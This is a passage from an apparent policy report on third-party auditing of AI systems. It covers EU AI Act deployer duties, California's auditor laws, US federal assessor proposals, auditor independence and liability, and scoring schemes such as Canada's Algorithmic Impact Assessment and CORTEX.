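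The medical evidence is much stronger on differences between places than on decline over time. It supports moving effort from the developer's laboratory to the hospital, but doesn't yet show how much effort the hospital should put into monitoring in later years. Researchers could find out by following one version of a model at, say, 30 hospitals for three years. If sensitivity ranged from 55% to 75% between hospitals but changed by only two points a year within each, a good local test at the start would be more useful than later monitoring. If sensitivity was similar across hospitals at first and then diverged, more monitoring would be justified.

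Researchers could use MetroHealth's existing records to check whether sensitivity fell from 60% to 50% between two quarters. MetroHealth recorded 1,850 sepsis cases in just over a year, or about 440 a quarter. Researchers need about 305 cases in each quarter to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

For each device recall, the FDA could record whether the fault existed at clearance, appeared at a new site or came with an update. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data, which would also produce evidence on devices that are never recalled. Developers of general-purpose models could run the same tests on every version and publish the differences in results, including for updates they consider too small to announce.

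## Who carries out each part and who answers for it

Each hospital that adopts a sepsis tool ought to test it before switching on the alerts. But the hospital may assume the company supplying the tool has already done this, while the company may assume it is the hospital's job. If a patient then dies, each can blame the other. Laws, contracts and guidelines are meant to prevent this confusion by assigning each task to a particular party.

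Five parties share the work: the provider, the deployer, the outside auditor, the sector regulator (such as the FDA or a bank supervisor), and the accreditation body, which checks that certifiers and other assessors are competent.

| | Compliance check | Sector-specific risk assessment | Ongoing monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Writes the documentation and often assesses itself | States the intended use and tests for its risks | Collects performance data, reports incidents, corrects faults |
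| Deployer | Follows the instructions and keeps logs | Tests the system on its own data and users | Watches daily use and can switch the system off |
| Outside auditor | Compares records with the rules | Challenges the provider's assessment or runs its own tests | Checks whether the monitoring would detect a failure |
| Sector regulator | Enforces the rules of its field | Decides, or reviews, which risks are acceptable | Receives incident reports and can order changes |
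| Accreditation body | Checks the competence of certifiers | Usually has no role | Re-examines certifiers at intervals |

The table describes common practice, and no single law assigns all of these responsibilities. An accreditation body may send someone to watch an auditor at work, but it doesn't judge the AI system, so an accreditation mark gives a buyer information only about the auditor.

### Provider and deployer duties under the EU AI Act

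The AI Act puts most duties for high-risk systems on the provider, which designs the system and can correct it. Deployers have fewer duties, mainly in Article 26, but breaching them carries the same maximum fines.

An employer that buys CV-ranking software has to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to overrule the software. It must tell applicants that the system is used in decisions about them. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. For example, it shouldn't feed in CVs in a language that the instructions exclude. It also has to monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first and then the authorities.

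The Act requires much less of deployers in assessing risk in their own setting. Under Article 27, some deployers must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use. These are mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers are exempt. Since the provider of CV software may assess itself, the AI Act allows an employer to use the software without an outside audit or an assessment of its own, although data protection law may require the employer to carry one out.

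A deployer can also become a provider, with all of a provider's duties. Under Article 25 this happens in three situations:

- **It puts its own name on a high-risk system.** A recruitment agency buys the CV software and offers it to clients under the agency's brand. The agency and the original provider can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- **It substantially modifies a high-risk system.** An employer retrains the software on its own past hiring decisions, which the provider did not foresee in its conformity assessment and which affects compliance.
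- **It gives another system a high-risk purpose.** An employer sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants.

The third situation is the easiest to get into by accident, because a human resources department could do it quickly with software it already has. The employer would then need technical documentation, a quality management system and a conformity assessment for a product whose inner workings it has never seen. The original provider normally has to hand over the necessary information and give reasonable technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company therefore has a good reason to put such a ban in its terms of use. An employer that ignores the ban still has to meet all of the duties, with little of the information it needs to do so.

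### The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines

Two roles are too few to describe many modern products. A hospital's chatbot may run on one company's computers, use a second company's model, access patient records through a third company's software and carry a fourth company's name.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, divides the work more finely, among five roles: the cloud provider, the model provider, the provider of the layer that connects models with data and tools, the application provider and the customer. Its AI Controls Matrix, first published in July 2025, lists 243 control objectives in 18 domains, and its 2026 guidelines address each role separately.

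To meet a requirement to log events, for instance, the cloud provider might record who had access to the servers, and the model provider might record which model version answered. The application provider might record what the user saw, and the hospital might record what the doctor did next. An auditor can check each role and find any that nobody filled. If the requirement were only to "keep logs", each organisation could show some logs and still leave some events unrecorded.

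The guidelines are voluntary and focus more on security and governance than on whether a tool is good for patients. They also can't determine who pays when something goes wrong. The Alliance runs an assurance programme based on the matrix, so it benefits when companies adopt it.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) combines a similar responsibility matrix with interview questions for each party, which an assessor uses to find out whether people did what the matrix assigned to them. The questions are useful because a company can fill in a matrix without telling the staff named in it.

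### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are AI auditors with proven expertise in assessing risk. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct.

An early version of SB 813, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have had the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators later dropped this presumption.

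The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood in June 2026, when it proposed a new commission that would write two tiers of standards. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), includes neither the commission nor the tiers.

| | June 2026 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Body in charge | A new seven-member commission | The existing Government Operations Agency |
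| Standards for AI systems | A minimum compliance standard and an advanced safety standard | None; the agency sets requirements for IVOs |
| Covered audit | A check of compliance with state law, or an assessment against the advanced standard | An audit of internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law |
| Expertise of an IVO | Judging whether systems substantially exceed the minimum and achieve demonstrable results | Assessing risks, and identifying the metrics and methods for doing so |
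| Review after deployment | Part of the advanced standard | No specific criteria |

The June version resembled the three-part division. Its minimum standard was a compliance check, while its advanced standard covered risk in light of a system's purpose and the people it affects, whether the system had kept that risk at an appropriate level, and whether it needed ongoing monitoring. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked the advanced standard because it gave careful developers a credible way to show they had done more than the minimum. TechNet, a trade association, objected that a California definition of "substantially exceeds compliance" would add to a patchwork of state rules.

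The enacted law does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. It gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors apply for designation and how they can lose it. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit under a standard the agency has identified is relevant but not conclusive, so the developer may present it to the court and the injured person may argue that it missed the problem. IVOs must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their own methods, funding and governance. An earlier version would have required them to report on whether existing safeguards were adequate, which would have given legislators more information about AI.

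Summaries of the law can be misleading. GovBuddy's summary, which appears above the final text, still describes the abandoned commission. The final text defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but it lets an IVO register without auditing compliance with state law. The agency will have to work out how the definitions and the registration rule fit together.

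AB 1405 is stricter. From 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must follow rules on independence:

- They may not audit a system or process that they materially helped to design, build or run.
- They may not assign anyone who worked for the client on the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months.
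- Nobody working on the audit may negotiate for a job with the client until it is over.

An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law allows an auditor to start work for the client immediately after signing a favourable report, as long as they didn't discuss the job during the audit.

The auditor's report must describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and important gaps in the evidence. The auditor gives the report to the client and keeps the supporting documents for at least ten years. The act doesn't require anyone to publish the report. People can report misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

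The act treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicate rules but gives accounting firms an advantage over small technical firms, which have to meet a new set of requirements.

Registration could be expensive for small firms. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the scheme. If the enacted scheme cost the same and 100 auditors covered it through equal fees, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year.

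The two laws regulate compliance work more strictly than risk work. A firm that audits a company's controls under state law will have to register, but one that tests a sepsis tool on a hospital's patients without assessing those controls probably won't, even though its mistakes could do more harm.

### Federal bills, Anthropic's framework and the White House accord

Other US proposals go further than California's laws and call for outside assessment of developers, as Illinois will from 2028. They differ in what the assessor should judge.

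As proposed in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a federally licensed IVO would use a single review to audit whether a developer complied with the law and assess whether its risk controls were adequate. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the text as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026 but had not formally introduced it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

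In July the sponsors moved the rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large frontier developers to have a competent third party audit their compliance every year. Very large developers would also need a licensed IVO to assess their risk controls. A developer would count as very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years.

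Anthropic's own proposal for legislation, which it published in June 2026 and the Assembly committee quotes at length, would require developers of advanced AI to engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement, in late September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

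| | Who chooses the assessor | Access | What the assessor judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Timely access to unredacted materials, staff and records | Compliance and adequacy of risk controls |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The developer | All materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary | Compliance with the developer's own framework |
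| FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The same, on request | Adequacy of risk controls |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer, from qualified evaluators | Unredacted risk report, the most capable models, and answers to reasonable questions | Adequacy of the risk report, and the level of risk |
| White House accord | The developer | No guaranteed right in the published accounts cited here | Whether internal controls work |

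In every row, the developer chooses. Licensing narrows the choice but doesn't remove it.

It makes sense for the FRONTIER Act to separate these tasks, because they need different skills. An accountant could check whether a developer ran every test it had promised, while the IVO would need people who can tell whether those were the right tests. But the IVO's judgement would be very hard to make, because the bill defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. One IVO might put the yearly chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people at 1 in 10,000, an average of ten deaths a year. Another might reasonably say 1 in 1,000, or 100 deaths a year. Neither could prove its figure, and both would still have to weigh it against expected benefits such as future medical discoveries.

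The bill would require an IVO to report at least every six months. If the IVO concluded that new information or a change to the model had invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to tell the government and the developer. It would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce to an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model.

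Whether anyone can stop a release matters as much as who assesses it. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares proposals on this point. The Great American AI Act would let attorneys general ask a court to intervene. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or deter a release that an outside assessment found unacceptably risky, while OpenAI's would give the government only an advisory role. Fathom sponsored SB 813 and campaigns for independent verification organisations (IVOs), so it isn't neutral about their merits. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* presents IVOs as one of two strong options. The other is to have CAISI, the federal body that evaluates AI models, decide whether a model is safe to release.

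None of these proposals was binding when its sponsors announced it, and Congress has moved slowly since. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The companies can act on the accord immediately, with a lot of freedom in how they do so. The accord calls on them to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outsiders to assess whether the controls work, with an independent board committee overseeing the response. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessment, what independence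 requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits.

Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. The firm would gain from the minimum qualifications Desai recommends, since it could probably meet them sooner than a new competitor. The criticism of the accord is still correct if the terms are as Desai describes them.

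### Payment by the audited company

Most auditors are paid by the companies they audit. This makes sense because the company that creates the risk bears the cost, the number of audits can grow with the industry, and legislators don't have to fund audits every year. Financial audits have long worked this way.

The usual safeguard is a ban on fees that depend on the audit's result. SB 813 makes this a criterion for IVOs. The FRONTIER Act would apply a similar ban to compliance audits and forbid a developer to hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. These rules prevent the crudest kind of influence, but they don't stop a company from hiring a more agreeable auditor the next year. Auditors of large online platforms have had to worry about this since X replaced FTI.

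Small firms are more exposed to pressure from the clients that pay them. Suppose an evaluator has four clients that each pay $1 million a year. If one leaves after a harsh report, the firm loses a quarter of its income. A firm with 2,000 such clients would lose 0.05%. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes the current funding of assessors as unsustainable because many are small and can easily come to depend on the companies they evaluate. Large accounting firms have a different conflict of interest. They may also sell tax or consulting services to the same client, so a harsh report could lose them much more than the audit fee.

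Developers can also influence an assessment through its timing and depth. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier AI companies, says developers may use outside assessments "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Developers know best when a model is ready for a meaningful test, but one that fears a bad result could use this discretion to avoid an assessment altogether.

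Pooled funding would let developers pay for evaluations without choosing their evaluators. For example, five developers could each pay $6 million a year into a fund, and a public body could assign evaluators to them in rotation. An evaluator that wrote a harsh report would keep its fee, and the developer couldn't replace it. Anthropic's framework supports government or pooled funding for evaluators, although it would still have developers engage them. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to support assessors with grants and competitions, and to consider expanding government capacity to evaluate models.

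Public funding has drawbacks too. A government can cut the budget after an unwelcome finding, and a body that assigns evaluators has to know which of them are competent. With rotation, a new team must learn how each company works every few years. These drawbacks seem acceptable for frontier AI, because there are few developers and a biased report could be very dangerous. A fund covering every employer that uses hiring software would be much harder to run.

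Insurers might be another source of demand for honest audits. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* examines this possibility. An insurer that pays for a hospital's mistakes wants to know how often the sepsis tool fails, and gains nothing from a flattering report. This incentive works best for harms common enough to price, and insurers may refuse to cover a catastrophe.

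### Licensing, liability and publication

Licensing gives the public some protection against incompetent auditors. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would create federal licensing, and the FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke a licence if an IVO lost its independence, misled the government or used obsolete methods. In a letter opposing an earlier version of AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other associations asked for something similar. They argued that whether auditors are bound by professional standards, with consequences for misconduct, matters more than whether they are "third party". The associations' members would be audited, however, and demanding a mature profession can also be a way to postpone audits until one exists.

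Their description of the problem is fair, however. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the UK's technology ministry, identifies quality, skills and access to information as challenges for the market. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) calls existing assurance work fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines whether turning it into a profession would help. But a government could set the entry requirements too early. Requiring ten years of experience for a licence, for example, would exclude nearly everyone who knows how to test a frontier model and leave the market to accountants. Accounting bodies are already in that market. The AICPA, the US accountants' association, recently announced a joint product that combines a standard security examination with technical tests of AI agents.

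Liability is the most contested issue. Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Supporters can argue that one claim of that size would bankrupt almost any evaluator, so few would take the work without immunity. Critics can answer that the fear of a lawsuit makes other auditors careful.

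The bill relies on the licence instead. An IVO would lose it if models it had verified turned out not to have acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and the developer had failed to act. This gives the IVO some reason to be careful, but also rewards excessive caution. An IVO that lists 200 possible weaknesses in every report is less likely to lose its licence than one that lists the five most serious, and the developer may then overlook those five. A cap on damages with compulsory insurance might be a better compromise, since a careless IVO would lose money without every IVO risking bankruptcy.

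Legislators also have to decide how an audit affects the developer's own liability. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than people. California's abandoned presumption of reasonable care carried that risk, since it would have given the developer of a certified model an advantage from the start of any lawsuit. The enacted rule, under which a court considers the audit as one factor among others, seems fairer because a thorough audit will help the developer much more than a superficial one.

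Anthropic's framework goes further on publication than the other proposals. Evaluators would publish their own reviews and say whether they disagreed with the developer's main claims. They would have to keep genuine secrets confidential but could otherwise criticise the developer's conduct freely. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. For IVO assessments, the government could see the full report and review redactions that looked too broad. AB 1405 is the weakest on publication because the client may keep the report to itself.

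Publishing audit reports exposes lenient auditors and lets outsiders compare companies. But staff may speak more openly to an auditor who won't publish, and a detailed report on a weak safeguard could help attackers. A practical problem in New York was that some employers paid for an audit and then kept it private. Sending every report to a regulator and publishing a summary written by someone other than the developer would address most of these problems.

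### Gaps between the parties

Even if every party does its job, the information needed to check a tool's performance can be split between them. Suppose the sepsis tool runs on the company's servers. The company has the scores and software versions but never learns which patients had sepsis. The hospital has the diagnoses but can't see the logs. Calculating how many cases the tool catches requires both sets of data, so neither party can tell on its own if that number has fallen.

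Some legal duties address such gaps, but contracts have to do most of the work.

| What is missing | Who has it | Who needs it | Legal duty in the EU | Useful contract term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | The provider, if it hosts the system | The deployer | Each keeps the logs under its own control | Export of all logs within two working days |
| Outcomes | The deployer | The provider | The deployer monitors use and informs the provider where relevant | Monthly figures by software version, without names |
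| Notice of a new model | The model's supplier | The provider of the product, then the deployer | A written agreement on information and technical access | 30 days' warning and access to the old version |
| Technical documents | The original provider | A deployer that has become a provider | Cooperation, unless the original provider ruled out high-risk use | Documents handed over before the change |

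The six-month minimum for logs is too short for some systems. An employer may need a year to learn whether the people it hired are good at their jobs, and by then it could lawfully have deleted the scores it needs for comparison. A contract should therefore base the retention period on how long outcomes take to appear, within the limits of data protection law. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, makes a related criticism of the FRONTIER Act, that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Investigators who arrive after an accident can't recreate missing logs by interviewing people about what they remember.

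Contracts can also make it hard to see who will pay. Suppose a vendor caps its liability at one year's fees, or $200,000, and a court orders the hospital to pay a patient's family $3 million. Even if the vendor was at fault, the hospital could recover at most $200,000 under the contract. The hospital may have signed the contract without anyone from the ward or the monitoring team reading that clause. The clause limits what the vendor owes the hospital, but doesn't release either of them from their duties to a regulator.

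Vendors may also be liable to people other than their customers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination case against Workday, which makes hiring software, to proceed on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers that used its products. If that theory succeeds, rejected applicants could hold vendors responsible as well as employers, and vendors would have a much stronger reason to ask for outcome data.

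An auditor can look for these gaps by following one real failure from start to finish. If the tool missed a septic patient, for example, the auditor would ask the nurse, the hospital's monitoring staff, the provider and the model's supplier what each knew that day, what they recorded and whom they were supposed to tell. There is a gap if two of them each say the other was responsible.

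## How the three parts are weighted and combined

An auditor who has finished all three parts of an audit may have three different answers. The company's documents are nearly perfect and its monitoring is good, but its sepsis tool misses too many patients on this ward. The hospital still has to make one decision, so it has to settle how much weight each part gets. Weight can mean four different things here:

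- **Points in a score.** Compliance counts for 40 of 100 points.
- **Power to block a release.** Nobody may switch on the alerts until the tool has caught 80 of 100 cases in a silent trial, whatever the other results.
- **Depth of evidence.** The hospital accepts the company's word on staff training but wants an independent test of sensitivity.
- **Time and money.** The auditors spend 200 hours on documents and 40 on the trial.

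Points, hours and blocking power can rank the three parts differently in the same audit. In this example, the documents take five-sixths of the hours, but the trial alone can stop the tool. Points and hours each come out of a fixed total, so giving more to one part leaves less for the others. Blocking power has no fixed total, so a hospital could give all three parts a veto.

None of the laws, standards and proposals discussed so far sets a percentage split between the three parts. Most laws instead determine which failures block a system and how much evidence is needed. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider has to meet every requirement for high-risk systems before sale, so excellent data does not make up for missing logs. The FDA asks for deeper evidence as risk rises. US bank supervisors come closer to dividing up time, since they want banks to give most attention to their material models.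 SaferAI's scores for frontier safety frameworks have fixed weights, but these apply to parts of a company's risk management, not to the three parts of an audit.

### Weighted sums and minimum scores

Someone who wants a single number will usually calculate a weighted sum:

*S* = *aC* + *bD* + *cM*

*C*, *D* and *M* are the scores for compliance, domain risk (the sector-specific assessment) and monitoring. Each score ranges from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to 1. Suppose a system scores 0.95 for compliance, 0.40 for domain risk and 0.80 for monitoring, and needs a total of 0.70 to pass.

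| Weights (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Compliance | Domain risk | Monitoring | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.72 | Pass |
| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.64 | Fail |

Both rows describe the same system, and only the weights have changed, to reflect a different opinion about what matters. Either set looks reasonable enough that a committee might adopt it.

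An auditor can check how much the result depends on that opinion by trying every possible set of weights. If all sets are equally likely, this system passes under about 59% of them and fails under 41%. An auditor who reports only "0.72, pass" leaves out how much the result depends on the weights.

More fundamentally, a sum lets a high score in one part offset a low score in another. Under the first set of weights, a company that loses 0.10 on domain risk can make up for it by gaining less than 0.09 on compliance. With perfect scores for compliance and monitoring, it could pass with a domain score of 0.15. The hospital would then have a well-documented, closely monitored tool that does badly at the job it was bought for, and patients with sepsis would not benefit from the good documentation.

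A minimum score for each part prevents a high score in one part from offsetting a low score in another. If every part needs at least 0.60, the system fails under either set of weights because its domain score is 0.40. The company then has to improve the system, since extra work on documents will not help.

Minimum scores also have faults. A system that scores 0.61 in every part passes, while one that scores 0.59, 0.95 and 0.95 fails, although many people would prefer the second. Each extra minimum also makes a good system more likely to fail because of measurement error. If a good system has a 5% chance of wrongly falling below each of three minimums, and those chances are independent, it has about a 14% chance of failing at least one. Minimums alone also cannot rank the systems that pass.

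A regulator can use both, with minimums to rule out serious weakness and a sum to compare the remaining systems. The system with 0.61 throughout would then fail, since its total is also 0.61. A regulator can also multiply the scores instead of adding them, with each score raised to the power of its weight. The first set of weights then gives 0.95^0.40 × 0.40^0.35 × 0.80^0.25, or about 0.67, which fails. A weak part lowers the total more under multiplication than under addition, and a score of zero anywhere makes the total zero. However, multiplication is harder to explain to a hospital board, and a plain minimum has most of the same effect.

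### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

The Canadian government has used a scoring rule since 2019. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, such as those on visas and benefits. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the directive as mandatory for federal institutions. A department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), and publish the result before it uses such a system.

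Canada uses the score to set the depth of evidence and the level of approval a system needs, not to decide whether the department may use it.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the current scoring. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
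| Project | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33% |

The total is the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation, meaning consultations and safeguards such as audit trails, data quality checks and ways to appeal. If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (62 of 77), it deducts 15% from the raw impact score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four impact levels.

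The levels then determine some of the requirements. The peer review column below follows the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The last two columns follow the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

| Level | Score | Peer review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
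|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one expert | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two experts, with two independent reports | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

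Monitoring doesn't appear in the table because departments must do it at every level. They must also test the data and the model before launch, consult their lawyers and tell people how to challenge a decision. Canada therefore sets the same minimum of compliance work and monitoring for every system, and only the extra scrutiny increases with the score. The Secretariat does suggest that departments update their answers more often for Levels III and IV, for systems that affect many people and for those in a fast-changing environment.

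The directive's 2023 text set no thresholds for monitoring, much like Article 72 of the AI Act. The Government of Canada's draft amendments, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that departments also record complaints, unexpected effects and every case where an official overrode the system, and use these records to correct faults. Overrides are a useful measure because they need no extra data collection and are available long before a court hears an appeal.

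### A study permit model worked through the score

In November 2025 Canada's immigration department published an assessment of a model that sorts applications to extend a study permit using a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions. According to Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025), the model can find a routine applicant eligible but cannot refuse anyone or recommend a refusal. It passes all other files to an officer, and an officer makes the final decision on every application.

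The department reported a raw impact score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69. With the current maximums, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The mitigation score is 69 ÷ 77, or 90%, which is above 80%, so the deduction applies.
2. The current score is 58 × 0.85, or 49.3.
3. As a share of the maximum, that is 49.3 ÷ 169, or 29%, which is Level II.

The department also reported Level II. Without the deduction, the score would have been 34%, which is still Level II, so the safeguards did not change the level. The department needed at least one outside expert to review the system, and it went further than its level required by leaving the final decision to an officer.

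The deduction can change a system's level when its score is near a boundary. A hypothetical system with a raw score of 48, or 28%, stays in Level II and needs a peer review if it has 61 mitigation points. With 62 points, its score falls to 40.8, or 24%, which puts it in Level I, where no peer review is required. The department fills in the form about itself, so a one-point difference in its own answers can determine whether an outsider has to review the system.

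At the top of the scale, safeguards count for much less. A system with a raw score of 90% would still score 76.5% after the deduction and stay in Level IV. This is sensible because it limits how far safeguards can offset a dangerous use, which an ordinary weighted sum does not.

### Problems with the Canadian score

Within the raw score, however, points from different areas can offset each other. The worst possible answers to all 20 impact questions add up to 52 points. A system with those answers and no points elsewhere would score 31%, or Level II, and under the 2023 text it could make decisions without a human. Hardly any real system would score zero in the other five areas, but a system with the worst impact answers would need about 35 more points from them to reach Level III. A rule such as "severe and irreversible harm means at least Level III" would keep such systems out of Level II.

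The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. A department that has never looked into a risk can therefore get a lower risk score than one that looked and found a problem. The second assessment, which departments complete just before launch, should replace some of the unknown answers, but the rule still favours departments that know less. Requiring the highest-scoring option for unknown answers would give departments a reason to find out.

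The form collects little explanation that an outsider could use to check the answers. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), which examines an assessment of Canada's visa triage system, reports that only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer. Peer reviewers can check the answers against the department's documents. They also confirm the impact level, and should not continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. But Level I systems don't need peer review, so nobody independent has to check the answers that put a system at that level. The department also picks its own reviewers and may pay them, though they have to declare the payment as a possible conflict of interest.

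The points come from expert judgement. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that staff at the Secretariat set each question's points by comparing its importance with that of the others, and have adjusted the scoring as they added questions. It is hard to say why data should be worth three points more than impact, or whether it should be worth 20 fewer.

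These changes make old and new scores hard to compare. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one system that helps manage recalculations of benefit claims show a raw score of 30 and Level I, while those for a similar system show a raw score of 27 and Level II. The lower score led to the higher level, probably because the departments used versions of the questionnaire with different maximum scores.

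Even so, publishing the assessments lets outsiders criticise them. Departments had published 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them from the immigration department, and Kaye describes these as the main public source of information on the systems that affect immigration lawyers' clients. Canada's score is more useful for getting departments to answer 106 questions in public than for measuring risk.

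### CORTEX

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a more elaborate score for the ways an AI system can fail. They began with more than 1,200 real incidents, mainly from the AI Incident Database, and sorted the failures into 29 groups, from faulty inputs to harm after release. An assessor scores each relevant group in five layers:

1. **Likelihood and impact.** The assessor multiplies the two and applies an exponential function, so the score climbs faster as the risk grows.
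2. **Governance and context.** Adjustments reflect the rules that apply, such as the AI Act, and how sensitive the use is.
3. **Technical exposure.** Adjustments cover matters such as drift, traceability and attacks.
4. **Deployment and residual risk.** Adjustments reflect the setting and the risk that remains after safeguards.
5. **Uncertainty.** Statistical methods combine the evidence and estimate how far the score could move.

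The layers mix all three parts of an audit. Governance is close to a compliance check, context and deployment belong to the sector-specific risk assessment, and drift belongs to ongoing monitoring.

The first layer uses an exponential function to give large risks extra weight, as a precaution. Suppose one failure has a likelihood times impact of 0.2 and another has 0.8. The second is four times the first, but with a function such as *e*^(3*x*) − 1, used here only as an example, it becomes about 12 times the first. A severe risk then outweighs several mild ones that would otherwise have added up to the same total. The size of this effect depends on the 3 in the exponent, which someone also has to choose.

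The last layer has two steps. Bayesian aggregation starts from an initial estimate and updates it as evidence arrives. If an assessor's initial estimate carries the same weight as seeing 2 failures in 100 uses, and the next 50 uses bring 4 failures, the estimate rises from 2% to 6 in 150, or 4%. Monte Carlo simulation then draws each uncertain input at random from its plausible range, computes the score, and repeats this thousands of times. An assessor might learn that a system's average score is 60 out of 100 but that one run in 20 gives more than 85. Two systems with the same average can differ a great deal in how often they produce such high scores, and a hospital would want to know which one does so more often.

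The simulation shows how much the score changes when the inputs change, but it cannot show that the weights are right, because it assumes them.

CORTEX has a better factual basis for its list of failures than for any weights an assessor puts on them. Incident reports show that a type of failure happens, but they don't show how often, because nobody knows how many times people used the systems without trouble. Thirty reported failures could come from a thousand uses or a hundred million. Organisations can tune the scoring algorithm's weights to suit a hospital or a bank, but two organisations that tune them differently can no longer compare their scores. Assessors could check a set of weights by scoring a few hundred systems, waiting two years, and seeing whether those with high scores had caused more harm.

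Muhammad and colleagues also overstate how new the idea is. They say algorithmic impact assessments offer commentary but no structured scores, although Canada's assessment had been producing scores for six years.

### AI Assurance Levels

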